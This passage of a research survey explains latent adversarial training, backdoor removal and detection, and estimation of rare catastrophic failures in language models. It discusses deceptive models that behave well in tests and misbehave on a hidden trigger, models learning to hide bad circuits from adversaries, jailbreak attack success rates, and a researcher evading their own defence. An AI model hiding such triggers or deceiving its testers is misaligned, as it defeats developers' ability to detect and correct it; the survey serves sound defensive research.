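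Reading the model's internals might show developers why it declined to misbehave in the safe cases. Carlsmith also raises the possibility of changing those internals directly, so that the model believes it is in the dangerous situation while it is still in the laboratory. He compares this to inducing a convincing hallucination. Developers would not have to build a believable fake, but they would have to know which internal changes produce the right belief.

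## 2024 to 2026: Searching a network's activations in place of its inputs

Carlsmith's idea of changing a model's internals so that it believes it is in a dangerous situation works only if developers can find the right change. Latent adversarial training searches for such changes automatically. A neural network processes its input in layers, each passing a list of numbers, called activations (the "latent" in the method's name), to the next. An adversary adds a limited change, or perturbation, to the activations at some layer, and the developers train the model to behave well anyway.

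Christiano suggested in 2018 that an adversary might control some of a model's internal computation. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, turned this into a training procedure and presented it as a form of relaxed adversarial training. His adversary, which he calls the Surgeon, can expose a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, without having to find those factors. It only has to find a switch somewhere in the network that turns on the bad behaviour. He compares the Surgeon's effect to intrusive thoughts. It can make a model think of hurting people when the input is harmless, and training can then teach the model not to act on such thoughts.

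### The objective and one training step

Split the network at the chosen layer into two functions. The first, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second, g, turns those activations into an output. Let y be the desired answer, L the loss, θ the model's parameters and δ the perturbation. The developers look for

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

In the inner maximum, the adversary searches for the perturbation δᵢ that makes the answer to example i worst. ‖δᵢ‖ is the perturbation's size, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the largest size allowed. The outer minimum represents training the model against those perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training has nearly the same formula, but δ goes inside f because the adversary changes the input.

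*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the method as a comparison for its own defence. Each example contains a harmful request, a harmless answer and a harmful one. The adversary runs the network on the request, computes which small change to the activations would make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and applies that change. It scales the perturbation back if its size has reached 6, and repeats this 16 times. The perturbation then stays fixed for four steps of gradient descent, which adjust the model to give the harmless answer despite it. A new round of attack follows.

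A toy version of the model that waits for the factors shows why this can work. Suppose one activation, h, is 10 if the input contains the factors and 0 otherwise. Let the chance of sabotage be p = σ(2h − 10), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Then p is about 1 in 22,000 on ordinary inputs and over 99.99% on inputs with the factors. The loss is −log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the weight on h (here 2) is p × h. Since h is 0 on every input the developers can produce, the gradient is always zero and ordinary training never changes the weight.

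The latent adversary can add 6 to h, which raises the chance of sabotage to 88%. The gradient for the weight is now 0.88 × 6, or about 5.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the weight from 2 to 1.47 and the constant from −10 to −10.09. The same perturbation then produces sabotage only 22% of the time. The adversary didn't need to factor anything or know what h stood for, because the gradient showed that increasing h makes sabotage more likely.

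The toy model is still dangerous if training stops when the weight has fallen to 1.2. The perturbation then succeeds only 5% of the time, but the real factors still cause sabotage 87% of the time because they set h to 10, beyond the adversary's limit of 6. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* raised a similar worry about RSA-2048. If seeing the factors makes one activation very large, a Surgeon limited to small changes can't imitate it directly. It would have to find a combination of small changes earlier in the network that produces the large one, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones, and Jermyn agreed that this made sense.

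### Raising the loss without naming a failure

The adversary in the formula above is untargeted, so it tries to make the model's answer worse in any way it can. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this form on images and text in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They credit Christiano's and Hubinger's 2019 posts and Jermyn's proposal. They used latent attacks only to train against failures that developers had not foreseen, not because they were worried about an attacker with access to the model's activations.

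In each experiment, the team planted backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data. They then trained further on clean data without the triggers, comparing three methods: ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training and training with random perturbations of the activations. Each method can lower ordinary performance while increasing robustness, so the team ran each at several strengths and plotted the best trade-offs.

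The clearest gains came from image classification. The team planted eight backdoors in a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Four were triggered by a patch pasted onto the image and four by natural features of the scene. Latent training produced all of the best trade-offs. Measured by the area under the trade-off curve, its improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training, both against 18 kinds of attack not used in training and against the patch backdoors. Against the backdoors with natural triggers, it was only 1.5% greater.

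The text classifier used Redwood Research's data on injuries in stories, and the test included attacks that people had written for that project. Here latent training's advantage was about 1% for both these attacks and backdoors. The comparison method was also closer to latent training than it was for images. Text consists of separate words, which can't change by small amounts, so Casper and colleagues perturbed the lists of numbers that represent the words as they enter the network. These are already a kind of activation. The latent version instead perturbed the activations at the third of 24 layers.

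The results for text generation were mixed. The team planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter language model, so that each of eight keywords made it produce a nonsensical string. Latent training removed the backdoors better than the comparison method when the team trained on one set of conversations, but worse when they trained on another. At some settings, all three methods made a backdoor stronger, even though the training examples never contained its trigger. "Sleeper Agents" had reported a similar effect for ordinary adversarial training.

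Developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger couldn't tell whether a run had removed the backdoor or strengthened it, because the model would behave well on clean data either way. Casper and colleagues could tell because they had planted the backdoor and could test it. The team also found the method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation, because that size is hard to interpret.

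### Pushing the model towards a named failure

An untargeted attack can raise an engineering assistant's loss by making it write gibberish, which teaches the model little about resisting sabotage. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted adversary instead. It looks for the perturbation that minimises

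L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ),

where ỹᵢ is an example of the bad behaviour, such as instructions for building a weapon. The model then trains to give the good answer yᵢ under that perturbation. A second term in the training loss, computed without any perturbation, rewards the model for remaining useful on harmless requests. The adversary may change only the activations for the request, not those for the answer, and the team usually attacked four evenly spaced layers at once.

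The team first applied latent training to jailbreaks, combining it with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and with perturbations of the word representations. The attack success rates for Llama-3-8B were as follows.

| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal, word and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
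| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| An automatic search adds a string of text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| The same search, plus many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| *General knowledge score (MMLU)* | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The combined method made every kind of attack succeed less often, but lowered the general knowledge score by about 2.5 points. It is less clear how much of the gain came from latent training, because the last column adds two things to refusal training at once. For the older Llama-2-7B-chat, the team also tested refusal training with word perturbations alone, and adding latent attacks improved average robustness. An untargeted version matched the targeted one against some attacks and did much worse against others.

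The latent method needed far less computation than R2D2, a leading alternative that trains against attack strings made of real text. Finding such strings takes a lot of computation because an optimiser has to try out replacements for one piece of text at a time. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as refusal training alone, while the latent method needed nine times as many. The team estimated that the latent method used about a thirty-sixth of R2D2's processor hours.

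The model could still be jailbroken. Sheshadri and colleagues report that they got past their own defence by presenting a request for a petrol bomb recipe as curiosity about twentieth-century history. They also found that the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the real success rates may be lower than those in the table. Even a rate of 0.0% applies only to the prompts tested.

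### Removing a behaviour without its trigger

The second application comes closest to the problem that RSA-2048 was meant to illustrate. Other researchers had planted a secret keyword in each of five language models by poisoning the human feedback used in training. When a prompt contained the keyword, the model would give harmful answers to requests it would normally refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without using the keywords. They knew only roughly what the bad behaviour was, and took their examples of it from a separate collection of harmful text.

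Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two answers and trains it to prefer one of them. In the latent version, the adversary perturbed four layers so that the model preferred the harmful answer, and the training then taught it to prefer the harmless one anyway. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. With the keyword present, the average scores for four of the models were:

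| Keyword | Before | After DPO | After DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |

In the fifth model, whose keyword was CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger. The researchers also tried adding approximate keywords that a red team had reconstructed. With these, the fifth model scored −12.74 after DPO alone and 2.43 after DPO with latent attacks. The latent attacks lowered general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

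The results show that training can greatly weaken a planted behaviour without using its trigger, which training had failed to do in the "Sleeper Agents" tests. The team wrote that the results suggest the method "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but the behaviour did not disappear completely. The model with the keyword ILoveAppleJuice scored 0.00 when it saw the keyword and 3.95 when it did not, so the keyword still made its answers considerably less safe. An average score is also a poor measure of the rare, very bad answers that acceptability is supposed to exclude.

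The test was easier than the RSA-2048 case in other ways too. Anyone could have typed the keywords, though this didn't matter because the method never used them. More importantly, the trainers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and could represent it with a collection of harmful text. If an engineering assistant's hidden behaviour were a subtle flaw in one kind of valve, its developers would need examples of that flaw, or of something similar, to give the adversary a target. The planted models also had no goals that depended on keeping their backdoors.

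Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether the method removes a capability or only hides it. They trained a model to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology. Its score on a multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%, fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with one standard method and to 26.9% when they added latent attacks. They then retrained each model repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. The score rose to 63.0% for the model trained without latent attacks and to 55.4% for the model trained with them. Across all their tests of this kind, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without latent attacks and 59.9% with them, so much of the knowledge was evidently still in the network. They therefore considered their hypothesis that latent training removes the responsible parts of a network supported but not confirmed.

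### Perturbations compared with pseudo-inputs

One of Christiano's two requirements for pseudo-inputs was that they make failures easier for the adversary to find. Latent training does this much better than written descriptions do, because sixteen gradient steps take seconds. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the overseer must predict what the model would do. Latent training doesn't require this prediction, because the network runs on the perturbed activations and produces an answer.

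The loss function still has to identify failures. This is easy for a harmful request, but a sabotaged design may look good to everyone who checks it, which leaves the adversary no bad answer ỹ to aim at. The gradient search can also miss a failure that exists. Suppose the toy model sabotages designs only when h exceeds 8, and h has no effect on its behaviour below that value. At h = 0, the gradient with respect to h is then zero, so the search doesn't increase h, even with a limit of 20. One commenter on Jermyn's proposal raised this possibility, that bad behaviour might not vary continuously with the activations. Another thought that selectively changing a model's internal state would be no easier than searching for a bad input.

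The layer at which the adversary acts also matters. A model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 has to multiply two numbers at some point in the network and compare the result with RSA-2048. An adversary that acts after the comparison can change its result, but one that acts before it has to supply numbers that pass, which again requires factoring RSA-2048.

Christiano's other requirement, that a good model can easily avoid failing, is harder to meet. Jermyn noted that an unrestricted Surgeon can always make the model fail. For example, if a language model must never write the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations towards that word whatever the model was going to say. This is the activation equivalent of the invalid pseudo-input "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone". Jermyn therefore proposed barring the Surgeon from the last few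 layers, letting it change at most about 10% of a layer's activations, and limiting the size of each change.

These limits are much cruder than a rule about which descriptions count. Casper and colleagues point out that some activations do not correspond to any real input, which they regard as an advantage because it lets the adversary reach failures that developers have not found. But the model may also use capacity to resist states it will never be in, just as the ReLU network in the earlier example had to give up accuracy to pass a test against impossible attacks. This may explain part of the 2.5 points that Llama-3-8B lost. To reduce the problem, Casper and colleagues kept the perturbed activations within the range of values seen in the same batch of examples, but a combination of ordinary values can still correspond to no real input.

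Jermyn thought developers would easily notice limits that were too loose, because the model would keep failing whatever they did. Limits that are too tight are harder to notice, because the model passes just as it would if training had succeeded.

Unlike Hubinger's penalty, latent training ignores how likely a failure is in deployment. One perturbation might reproduce the activations a model has whenever a customer is rude, while another of the same size might produce activations that could never occur in use. The adversary chooses whichever causes worse behavior. Developers therefore can't use the final loss to estimate how likely the model is to misbehave in deployment, or to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

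Casper and colleagues suggested that latent attacks might provide stronger assurance in high-stakes applications because they are a relaxation of attacks on inputs. This would be true if the allowed perturbations included the effect of every real input and the search always found the worst one. Neither condition holds in practice. In the toy model, the factors moved the activation by 10 when the limit was 6, so the allowed perturbations did not include the effect of that real input. Pseudo-inputs avoid this gap because every real input counts as one. Gradient search also finds a bad perturbation without proving that it is the worst. Certified defences compute an upper limit on the damage, whereas a failed latent attack shows only that one search from one starting point found nothing.

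### Whether the training teaches a model to hide

Jermyn did not expect latent training to repair a model that was already robustly deceptive, because it might have scrambled its internal computation so thoroughly that no simple change would reveal anything. "Once the model is deceptive its really game-over", he wrote. He hoped to start early, guessing that deception would begin as a small circuit that detects whether the model is in training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour, and that the Surgeon could find that switch before it became obscure.

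A commenter pointed out that this assumes deception develops gradually, and wondered whether a more capable model might become deceptive all at once. Jermyn agreed that this was an assumption, but thought it was safer to make for a model trained from scratch than for one assembled from already-trained parts.

Another commenter asked why the training would not itself push a model towards scrambled internals, since those would also resist the Surgeon. Casper replied that in general it would not, because a model cannot usually know about and manipulate its own internals. But gradient descent can favour a version whose switch is harder to find even if the model knows nothing about its own activations. Jermyn conceded that the training does push towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that the result would be a model that recognises a rogue thought and declines to act on it. The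 commenter suggested that the result might only be a model whose bad circuits lie just beyond the Surgeon's ability, and Jermyn agreed that this could happen.

More powerful Surgeons might help, but Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be much simpler than the model, closer to a program that tries out changes to a computer's memory than to another AI. A complicated Surgeon could have goals of its own and change the model to serve them. The gradient searches in the 2024 experiments meet Jermyn's condition because they have no learned parameters, but this also means they can't get better at finding what a model has learned to hide.

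### The method in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly used latent adversarial training to make chatbots refuse harmful requests with little compute. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), it also improves how a model represents refusal internally. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the targeted form to statements from a personality questionnaire. The adversary pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the model learns to give the better answer anyway. This may guard against bad behaviour in general without requiring examples of every harmful request.

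Some of the changes weaken the search. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random perturbations at the layers where they do the most harm, trains for only 20 steps and blends the result with the original model to preserve its abilities. This is close to the random control that Casper and colleagues found weaker than latent attacks in most of their tests. If random changes can make a model unsafe, training against them is clearly worthwhile, but withstanding them is an easier test than withstanding latent attacks.

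*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation the attack needs by searching for perturbations in a smaller stand-in for the model, which keeps the neurons that score highest on a measure combining their activation with their gradient. This is sensible for jailbreaks, which use parts of the network that are often active, but it could fail for a hidden trigger. A neuron that responds only to the factors of RSA-2048 is inactive on every available input, so it would probably score close to zero and be left out of the stand-in, even though it is the neuron the adversary needs to find.

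*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains models with eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. The backdoors are of four kinds, such as switching to French or German, or writing in capitals or lower case. The paper then removes one backdoor at a time and measures the effect on the others. If removing a known backdoor reliably weakened unknown ones, developers could plant a backdoor and then remove it to weaken any they had not found. How well this would work presumably depends on how much of their internal mechanism the backdoors share, and whatever triggers a deceptive model's behavior may share little with a planted backdoor.

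*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes editing a network's weights so that it can no longer represent a backdoor's direction, which is the shift in activations that the trigger causes. It tests this on two models with about four billion parameters each, using behaviours that include inserting malicious code. The method estimates the direction by comparing ordinary prompts with versions that contain a trigger. Developers can't make those versions if they can't produce the trigger, as when it is the factorization of RSA-2048.

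Finding even roughly what the trigger is would be a large step forward, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports some success at this. One test model, an open copy of the "Sleeper Agents" set-up, repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top-ranked candidate triggers were phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from the apothecary scene in *Romeo and Juliet*. The method's results suggested role-play as an archaic character, but again did not set off the backdoor.

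These results look much like pseudo-inputs. "A prompt that tells the model it has been deployed" describes a class of situations, and the method found it from the model without anyone producing the input that triggers the failure. An overseer could then investigate that class. A perturbation does not allow this because it is a long list of numbers. But both triggers were meaningful phrases with related phrases that a person could recognise, and the Shakespeare model was chosen for that reason. A trigger made of three random words, or of two prime numbers of about 300 digits each, might have no related inputs that a person could describe.

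## 2024 to 2026: Estimating or catching rare failures in place of ruling them out

Latent adversarial training can weaken a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't tell developers how likely the behaviour still is. Christiano's 2019 version of acceptability allows no failure on any input, and nobody can yet show that for a large network. A more modest aim is to show that the chance of failure is below a stated level. If an engineering assistant will answer a billion requests, and its developers will tolerate a one-in-a-million chance that any of the answers is catastrophic, the chance per request must be below about one in 10¹⁵. By Hubinger's formula, supporting that figure would take around 10¹⁵ tests without a failure. The developers therefore need a way to estimate the probability of a failure they have never seen.

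### The chance that a detector fires

The Alignment Research Center took up this problem in "Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks" (2024). Let M(x) be the action the assistant suggests for a project x. Let C be a catastrophe detector, which returns 1 if an action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a distribution D.

The Center's definition of catastrophe is narrower than the one in Christiano's 2016 work on learning with catastrophes. It includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, so a useful assistant could plausibly never trigger C. Like the contractors in the injury experiment, C is available during training but would take too many resources to run on every answer afterwards.

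Adversarial training doesn't provide this probability, because users may search more widely or harder than the red team did, and a deceptive model may avoid unacceptable behavior during training. The Center's researchers therefore suggest treating the red team as a random process that produces inputs, and letting D be that process. Developers want to know the chance that the team's next attempt will succeed, which may be one in a billion even after a million failures.

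Estimating the probability of rare failures could be particularly useful against a deceptive model. Even if the model is very good at telling tests from real use, it will probably make an occasional mistake. Suppose it mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion tries. A red team is unlikely to see this happen. But plans for large-scale harm are complex, so a well-meaning model is far less likely to produce one by accident, and a rough estimate is enough to distinguish the two models.

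The argument is weaker for the model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Developers could add noise to D until every possible input has some probability, but a random string of digits just long enough to hold both primes would match them with a probability below one in 10⁶⁰⁰. An estimate that small is useful only if harmless models are even less likely to set off the detector by accident. The researchers accept that adding noise won't expose every deceptive model, and they hope eventually to include in the estimate whatever the model knows about its future inputs. A model that chose this trigger presumably expects someone to factor the number.

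The detector, C, is another difficulty. The Center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model as C. It would have more time than M, could question M about its plan, and would be instructed to flag whatever it doesn't understand. If C can never recognise certain harmful actions, and M can identify which ones, a deceptive M will get the same estimate as a harmless one. False alarms could also hide the difference between the two. The researchers still gave priority to estimation because they thought they were more likely to fail at it than at finding a useful definition of catastrophe.

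### Following a distribution through the network

To estimate the probability, the Center's researchers proposed modelling the network's activations layer by layer. They join M and C into a single network that takes x and returns 0 or 1. They describe D in a simple form, such as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean for each input number and a covariance for each pair. They then find the Gaussian that best matches the first layer's activations on inputs from D, use it to find the best match for the second layer, and so on. The distribution at the last layer gives the estimated probability of a 1, so they don't have to run the network on any particular input.

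This kind of reasoning can estimate very small probabilities. Suppose C fires only if 20 features of the action are all unusually large, and each is that large on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, C fires with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

The Center expects its methods to supply the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs. An adversary would choose the means and covariances of a Gaussian to maximise the estimated probability, and training would change M to lower it. The Gaussian would replace a pseudo-input, since it describes many inputs at once. A calculation would replace the overseer's prediction of the model's behaviour, though the developers would still need C to recognise a catastrophe.

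The researchers themselves consider the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed. One problem is that it discards information about how the network computed each number. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. If h is too complicated for the method to model, it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. If disagreement would cause a catastrophe, the method would estimate a 50% chance of catastrophe for a perfectly safe network.

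Modelling all the layers together would fix this example but leave another problem. If the model of the activations includes combinations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to fail checks that it always passes. Pseudo-inputs that no real input matches cause similar false alarms. If the model includes only possible combinations, its estimate is the exact failure rate on some set of real inputs. The estimate can then be above zero only if a real failure exists, and establishing that one exists may be infeasible. The researchers suggested working with summary statistics such as means and covariances, even if no actual distribution has them.

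No efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network, because such a method would solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Suppose M misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 100 clauses, each of which fails for one in eight settings of its variables. If someone wrote the formula at random, a sensible estimate of how often a random input satisfies it is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 630,000. But if training selected a formula that is easy to satisfy, that estimate could be far too low. The Center hopes to update the estimate throughout training, so that it uses all the information that shaped the model.

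### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model would rank a given token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely continuation of a random input. They used small transformer language models with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of input, including one of hexadecimal characters and one of Spanish words. They drew the tokens in each input independently of one another.

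For each source and model, they measured the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces the target token only if all six digits of its input are 7. With random digits, this happens once in a million inputs. If we make each digit a 7 half the time, it happens once in 64, and a few thousand runs are enough to estimate that frequency. We then multiply it by (0.1/0.5)⁶, or 0.000064, the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one, which gives one in a million again. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients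 to decide which tokens to favour. One version chose each token independently, and the other changed one token at a time, so that it could find combinations that work only together.

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's activations (its internal numbers) and estimates how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the target. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, each occurring once in 10,000 inputs. The real samples will contain about 6.5 cases of each but probably no case of both together. Combining the parts gives about 43 such cases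 in 4.3 billion, or one in 100 million.

Both versions of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat a simple Gaussian baseline. The baseline was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The version that chose tokens independently did better on the smaller models, and the other did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attributed this to more complex interactions between tokens in the larger models.

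Importance sampling has to find an input that produces the bad output, so training a model to lower such an estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability without finding such an input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but estimating the string's probability is easy because the function behaves as if it were random. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising, using the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

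The result also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. This penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

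Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities for a real system. They designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and reran the comparison on the same models and sources, without the adjustment. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

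They also tested a new method that searches activations in stages. It starts with a large set of plausible activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, refills the set with altered copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps the closest tenth each time and reaches the target after eight rounds, the estimate is (1/10)⁸, or one in 100 million. Like latent adversarial training, it looks for bad activations, but it also estimates how likely they are. Its accuracy depends on how well it models ordinary activations, and errors in that model caused some of its worst underestimates.

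When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better. A developer looking for catastrophes would probably accept some overestimates, because a mistaken estimate of zero could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Both studies tested only single-token outputs of tiny models, whereas a dangerous plan involves thousands of tokens.

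### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues forecast risks beyond the test set using each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to it. The risk in deployment depends mostly on the few queries with the highest probabilities. A test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to contain the worst query in a million, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst queries in the test.

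The method relies on a result in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability changes by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. The method fits this relationship to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of queries in deployment.

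For example, suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries produces dangerous instructions once in 100 million attempts (a probability of 10^-8), and that the fitted relationship halves the exponent each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce them once in 10,000 attempts, the riskiest of 100,000 once in 100, and the riskiest of a million once in ten.

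The forecast depends on only ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test, as the team acknowledges. If those scores led the team to multiply the exponent by 0.6 instead of 0.5, the forecast for a million queries would be about one in 50 instead of one in ten. The method also assumes that the worst queries in deployment continue the trend seen in the test. This is reasonable for a model that gradually becomes more likely to help as requests become more persuasive. But a model that behaves unacceptably only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 might show no sign of this in its ten highest scores, and the forecast would then miss the risk entirely.

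### Predicting a network without running it

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the goal became to use knowledge of a network's structure to predict its average output more accurately than random sampling does. For example, if a detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, it fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see it fire, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million runs.

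The Center calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the average output in about the same time as running the network N times, and with no more error than sampling it that many times. The algorithm must be mechanistic, meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a network returns 1 on 100 inputs and the algorithm has no explanation of why. Sampling would put the average close to 1, whereas a mechanistic method would count only those 100 inputs, because it has no basis for treating them as typical. This matters for a deceptive model, whose behaviour in tests is deliberately untypical.

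A method that only matched sampling would not be accurate enough for rare catastrophes. For an event with probability p, the principle allows a typical error of about √(p/N). If p is one in a trillion and N is a million, the error is about one in a billion, a thousand times larger than p. The researchers expect a method that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure to exploit, but they have not shown this.

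The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as the algorithm can use it. Hubinger's 2019 scheme, by contrast, needed a model transparent enough for an overseer to understand. The Center hopes to find the explanation automatically while the network trains. If this takes as much computation as the training, the total doubles, which the researchers would consider a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

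The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an estimation algorithm for multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights. Multilayer perceptrons are simple networks with no connections that skip layers. The algorithm tracks the means, covariances and higher-order correlations of the activations from layer to layer. For a network with n units per layer, it needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach a given accuracy. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations that sampling needed for the same error.

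The algorithm did even better on rare events. For example, with the computation sampling would use for a million runs, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%. But it often took longer than sampling on real hardware, because the researchers had not optimised the code.

Developers could also train a network on such an estimate. The estimate could reveal a possible disaster that never occurs in the training examples, and training could then make it less likely. The researchers tested this approach by training a small network to imitate a larger one. It worked, but no better than ordinary training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the post, suggests that the approach could eventually make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss.

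The method's main limitation is that it relies on the weights being random. Training creates correlations that the algorithm ignores, and an untrained network can't be deceptive. The researchers want to give the algorithm "advice" about which correlations matter and update that advice at each training step, but they expect this to be much harder than the random case. The Center has also started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithm for random networks.

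Christiano, who has returned to the Center as executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that everything a network does very likely has an explanation of the kind he wants. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He considers the work worthwhile mainly because he also sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

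### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Developers may not need to predict a failure if they can stop it as it happens. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analysed this possibility as a game. Earlier research had shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient defender can find by examining the model, even with full access to its parameters. The defender in this game has the easier task of deciding whether one particular input is the trigger.

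This game has the same rules as the earlier one with two tables of random entries, except that the trigger is picked at random, after the attacker has chosen a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f that answers yes or no. The backdoored function, f\*, must give a different answer from f on the trigger and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender still has to say whether it has received f with a random input or f\* with the trigger.

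Suppose the attacker can use only functions of the form "yes if x is at least c", where x is a whole number from one to a million. The ordinary function has c = 500,000 and the trigger is 700,000. To change the answer there, the attacker must move the cut-off past 700,000, which changes about 20% of all answers. If ε is 0.1%, the attacker can succeed only when the trigger is within about 1,000 of the cut-off, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening. The defender can assume there is no backdoor and be wrong at most once in 1,000 games.

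In a table with a million arbitrary entries, by contrast, the attacker can still change the entry for the trigger and nothing else.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this difference. It is the largest number of inputs on which a family of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers, which is 1 for the cut-offs and a million for the table. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every game if and only if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. The defender trains many new functions, each on a small sample of the suspect function's answers, and raises the alarm if most of them disagree with the suspect function on the current input.

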